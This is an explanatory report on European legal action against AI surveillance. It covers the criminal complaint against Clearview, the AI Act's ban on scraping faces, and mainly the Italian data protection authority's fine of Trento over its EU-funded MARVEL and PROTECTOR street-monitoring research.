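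noyb has meanwhile tried the criminal law. On 28 October 2025 it filed a complaint with Austrian prosecutors, which could expose Clearview's executives to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). This might worry them more than another fine, since executives may want to travel to Europe even if their company has no business there. But a complaint is not a charge, and the prosecutors would first have to take up the case. Italy has a criminal penalty of its own: the Garante warned in its decision that ignoring the ban on processing could lead to between three months and two years in prison.

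### What the AI Act adds

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. An authority that applies this ban has to show that the scraping was untargeted, so a search for pictures of one missing person would not count. It does not have to weigh Clearview's interests against people's rights or prove that the company monitors anyone. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which is higher than under the GDPR. The percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, as under the GDPR.

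The AI Act's ban may not apply to Clearview. The Act covers foreign companies that put a system on the EU market or whose system's results are used in the EU, and Clearview says it has no customers there. But the GDPR can apply when the people in the photographs are in the EU, wherever the customer is. The ban will probably matter more to a company that wants to sell a similar service to European police forces. Such a company would be easier to fine than Clearview if it had an office or a bank account in the EU.

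## Why did the Garante fine Trento for AI surveillance research?

On 11 January 2024 the Garante fined the municipality of Trento, a city in the Italian Alps, €50,000. It had begun its inquiry after the press reported that the city was testing three AI systems with EU money. Unlike Clearview, Trento could not argue that the Garante had no authority over it. It argued instead that it was doing scientific research in good faith and had anonymised the recordings. According to Rappler, Trento was the first local administration in Italy to receive a penalty over data from AI tools.

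### The three projects

The city's local partner in all three projects was the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research foundation based in Trento.

MARVEL ran from January 2021 to December 2023 and used street video and sound to look for signs of danger. The project page, Comune di Trento's *MARVEL*, lists fights, drug dealing, gatherings, accidents and traffic jams among the events the software should recognise. The cameras and microphones were in four squares and a car park, according to FBK's *Artificial intelligence for urban security*, and a scream or a bang could lead to an alert to the local police. The EU contributed nearly €6 million to the whole project, and Trento's share was €210,000.

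PROTECTOR aimed to prevent hate crimes and terrorist attacks at places of worship. It combined camera footage with posts from Twitter and YouTube, which the software searched for hate speech and negative emotions. *Italy*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that the project received €1.8 million from the EU's Internal Security Fund and chose Antwerp, Sofia and Trento as its test cities. The project ended on 30 April 2023.

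PRECRISIS began the next day as a continuation of PROTECTOR. It was meant to find weak points in public spaces and simulate what might happen before, during and after an attack. The Garante did not penalize the city for PRECRISIS because the project had not processed any data when the case was decided.

None of the three projects appears to have used facial recognition, so the moratorium did not apply. FBK says the MARVEL recordings did not allow it, and the sensitive data the Garante objected to concerned crime and religion, not biometrics.

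Like SARI Real Time, MARVEL analysed everyone in view. The Garante found that the people in the recordings were identifiable even though the software had hidden their faces. So a city that doesn't use facial recognition avoids the moratorium, but it may still be processing personal data about thousands of people without a legal basis.

### One recording, from the square to the partners

Suppose a woman in a yellow coat crosses Piazza Duomo one morning in 2023, telling a friend about a hospital appointment. One of the city's existing security cameras films her. A microphone may record her too, since the city had installed six devices with microphones in the streets that February.

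At this point her face and voice are still recognisable. The city said it anonymised the data immediately after collecting them, using FBK's software to alter faces and voices beyond recognition. Other software then scanned for a fight, a crowd or a scream. The city planned to do this analysis close to the cameras instead of in the cloud, a sensible precaution because fewer copies of the footage have to be sent elsewhere. But it also used some of the data to train the algorithms and shared data with its project partners.

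The Garante found that this anonymisation did not do enough to prevent people from being re-identified. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision about two traffic cameras in Milan, cites the Trento case and repeats the reasons. Someone with a blurred face may still be identifiable from their build, clothes or position. The location can help identify them, for instance if the camera faces a school or a doctor's surgery, and so can their route from one camera to the next. A witness, or a newspaper that reported what happened in the square, may also have information that helps identify them.

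A colleague who saw the yellow coat that morning could therefore recognise the woman in the blurred video. Changing her voice in the audio would not remove a friend's name or the time of an appointment if she mentioned them. FBK says that nobody could listen to conversations in the recordings, while the Garante criticised the city for not telling people that the microphones might record what they said. Both could be right if the software made the speech unintelligible only after the microphone had picked it up. Either way, the GDPR would apply from the moment the microphone recorded her.

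The Garante treats data as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person, directly or indirectly, with the money, technology, skills and time available to whoever tries. One could object that this is too demanding, because the GDPR refers to the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and hardly anyone would go to much trouble to identify a passer-by in old training footage. The objection is fair for footage that stays in a laboratory, but weaker when the police receive the data, because they have reasons to identify people and other records to compare the footage with.

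There is also a technical problem that better blurring would not solve. The company that ran the Milan cameras explained that it could hide faces without much loss, but that its software needed the outlines of people's bodies to learn to recognise pedestrians. The same must be true of software that learns to recognise fights. The Garante replied that the project's needs were irrelevant to whether the data were personal. That is legally correct, but it means that a city will find it hard to train this kind of software on truly anonymous street footage, so it needs a legal basis for using personal data.

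### What the Garante found

Trento had no such legal basis. Biometric Update's *Italian data regulator not standing for privacy violations by city or company* quotes the Garante's finding that the city "does not include scientific research among its institutional purposes". A public body normally has to show that the law gives it the task it is using the data for. A university can point to its research role, but a municipality needs another provision. The looser rules that Parliament adopted alongside the moratorium would not have helped much, because they only make it easier for a public body to use data for tasks it already has. The EU grants paid for the research but did not authorise the city to film people for it.

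This part of the decision is narrow because it concerns who did the research. In the Milan case, the Garante dropped the charge about the legal basis after the company pointed out that it was a private-law body, even though the city owned all of it. A private company can rely on its legitimate interests, but a public authority carrying out its tasks cannot. It is a bit strange that a company may find it easier to establish a legal basis than the city that owns it.

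Trento probably could not have solved its problem by giving MARVEL to a company, though. The Milan cameras only counted pedestrians and vehicles, while the Trento projects involved data about crimes and religious beliefs, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A video of a drug deal is evidence of an offence, and a camera outside a church or mosque can show who goes in to pray. In *Verso una città smart e dispotica*, the legal scholar Caso (2024) reports that the Garante considered the missing legal basis more serious because of these data.

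The Garante also objected to Trento sharing data with third parties, which in PROTECTOR included the Antwerp police and the Bulgarian interior ministry. This makes the research defence harder to sustain, since someone walking past a church in Trento would hardly expect a foreign police force to get the footage.

The city had put up warning signs and published a longer notice on its website, but neither properly explained what it was doing with the data. The failure to mention the microphones matters a lot because people are used to security cameras that record silent video, and they may say things in a square that they would not say next to a microphone.

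Accounts differ on whether Trento carried out an impact assessment. Caso and Statewatch report that it had not, while two city councillors later wrote that the Garante had found shortcomings in the assessment. These accounts could both be accurate if Trento's case resembled the Milan case, where the company had written an assessment but could not prove that it had done so before filming began. The Garante treated that as a breach of the duty to carry one out. It is not clear whether this also happened in Trento.

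### The penalty and the city's defence

The city could halve the €50,000 fine by paying within 30 days. The Garante also banned the city from using the data it had collected, ordered it to delete them, and published the decision. Caso explains that the fine was fairly low because the Garante accepted that the city had acted in good faith. The fine still equalled almost a quarter of the city's budget for MARVEL, or about 12% with the discount.

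The claim of good faith is credible, since the city and FBK had described the projects openly online and the EU had chosen to fund them. But good faith only affects the size of a fine and doesn't make up for the lack of a legal basis.

The scientific purpose is a better defence, because the GDPR makes some allowances for research, such as letting researchers reuse data collected for another purpose if they have suitable safeguards. They still need a legal basis, however, and research and police work were hard to separate in Trento. Caso describes the purpose of the processing as training software, but the local police took part in the projects, and both FBK and the city described a system that would send the police alerts. If officers go to a square because of an alert, the people there are subject to policing as well as research.

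FBK might have been in a stronger position if it had run the research alone, since research is its purpose. It would still have had to justify using data on crime and religion, and would have faced the same problems with anonymisation. The Garante apparently fined only the city.

Trento's mayor, Franco Ianeselli, gave a more political defence. In an interview with *La Repubblica* that Caso quotes, he said the city could either develop these tools locally or fall behind and have to use other people's, perhaps designed with less care. His argument has some merit, because a city that buys finished software may not know whose footage the developer trained it on and has less chance to correct its mistakes.

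Caso doubts that these are the only two options. He also asks what scientific basis there is for software that is supposed to detect danger, whether citizens have a right to know how it works, and whether the local police should have more power over public security. In his view, these are political choices that lawyers cannot settle just by interpreting regulations.

The question about the scientific basis is especially apt for drug dealing. A camera can only show two people meeting briefly and exchanging something small, which also happens when someone returns a friend's keys. A scream is easier to detect, but it might come from a child playing.

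Ianeselli's argument is a reason for Parliament to authorise this kind of research, but it doesn't explain why the city could start without authorisation. A third option, at least for part of the work, was to pay actors to stage fights and ask for their consent. The footage would have been less realistic and more expensive, but the city would not have had to record everyone who crossed Piazza Duomo.

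### What happened afterwards

On 24 January 2024 the city said it would consider challenging the decision in court. There is no public sign that it filed a challenge. In September 2024, *Dal panottico alla dashboard della smart city securitaria* (Tropea, 2024) still mentioned litigation only as a possibility. Paying the reduced fine settles a case of this kind, so the city had to choose between the discount and an appeal.

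It is also unclear, almost three years after the order, whether the city has deleted the recordings. On 5 November 2025 Giulia Bortolotti and Alessia Tarter, two councillors from the Onda group, asked the mayor in writing whether it had. In Comune di Trento's *Attuazione del provvedimento del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (2025), they also asked which part of the budget the fine had come from, and whether the city had reported to the Garante within 30 days, as the decision required. Their other questions were whether anyone had been held responsible and what legal and technical checks the city would make before future projects. No reply from the mayor seems to be public.

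The councillors noted that Agostino Ghiglia, the board member who had presented the case, had attracted media attention over his relations with Fratelli d'Italia, but added that this did not make the city's failings less serious. Two months earlier, a council committee had examined a new city regulation on personal data, according to Comune di Trento minutes (2025), but it is not clear that the fine prompted the regulation.

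The Garante had offered to help Trento and other cities use AI lawfully, but at least one more city soon got into trouble. Tropea describes a June 2024 decision about a provincial capital that had launched a seemingly privacy-friendly app to tell registered users when they entered an area under video surveillance. The city had not properly assessed the risks before the launch, and its data protection officer raised the problem too late.

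Italian law on research has changed since the Trento decision, but the changes would not obviously have made MARVEL lawful. Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2024* (2025) records an April 2024 reform of Article 110 of the privacy code, which concerns medical research. Law 132/2025, the AI law under which the government wrote the police decree, declares some AI research, mainly in health care, to be in the substantial public interest. A later annual report, available from Certifico, lists new conduct rules for statistical and scientific research, but such rules cannot make research one of a city's tasks.

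Article 59 of the AI Act is more promising for cities. It allows developers to reuse personal data in a regulatory sandbox, a test environment supervised by the authorities, to build certain AI systems in the public interest, including for public safety. They must show that anonymised or artificial data would not be good enough, and delete the personal data afterwards. The article covers only data already collected lawfully for another purpose, so it might help a city that wants to use footage from its existing security cameras, but not one that installs new microphones for the experiment, as Trento did.
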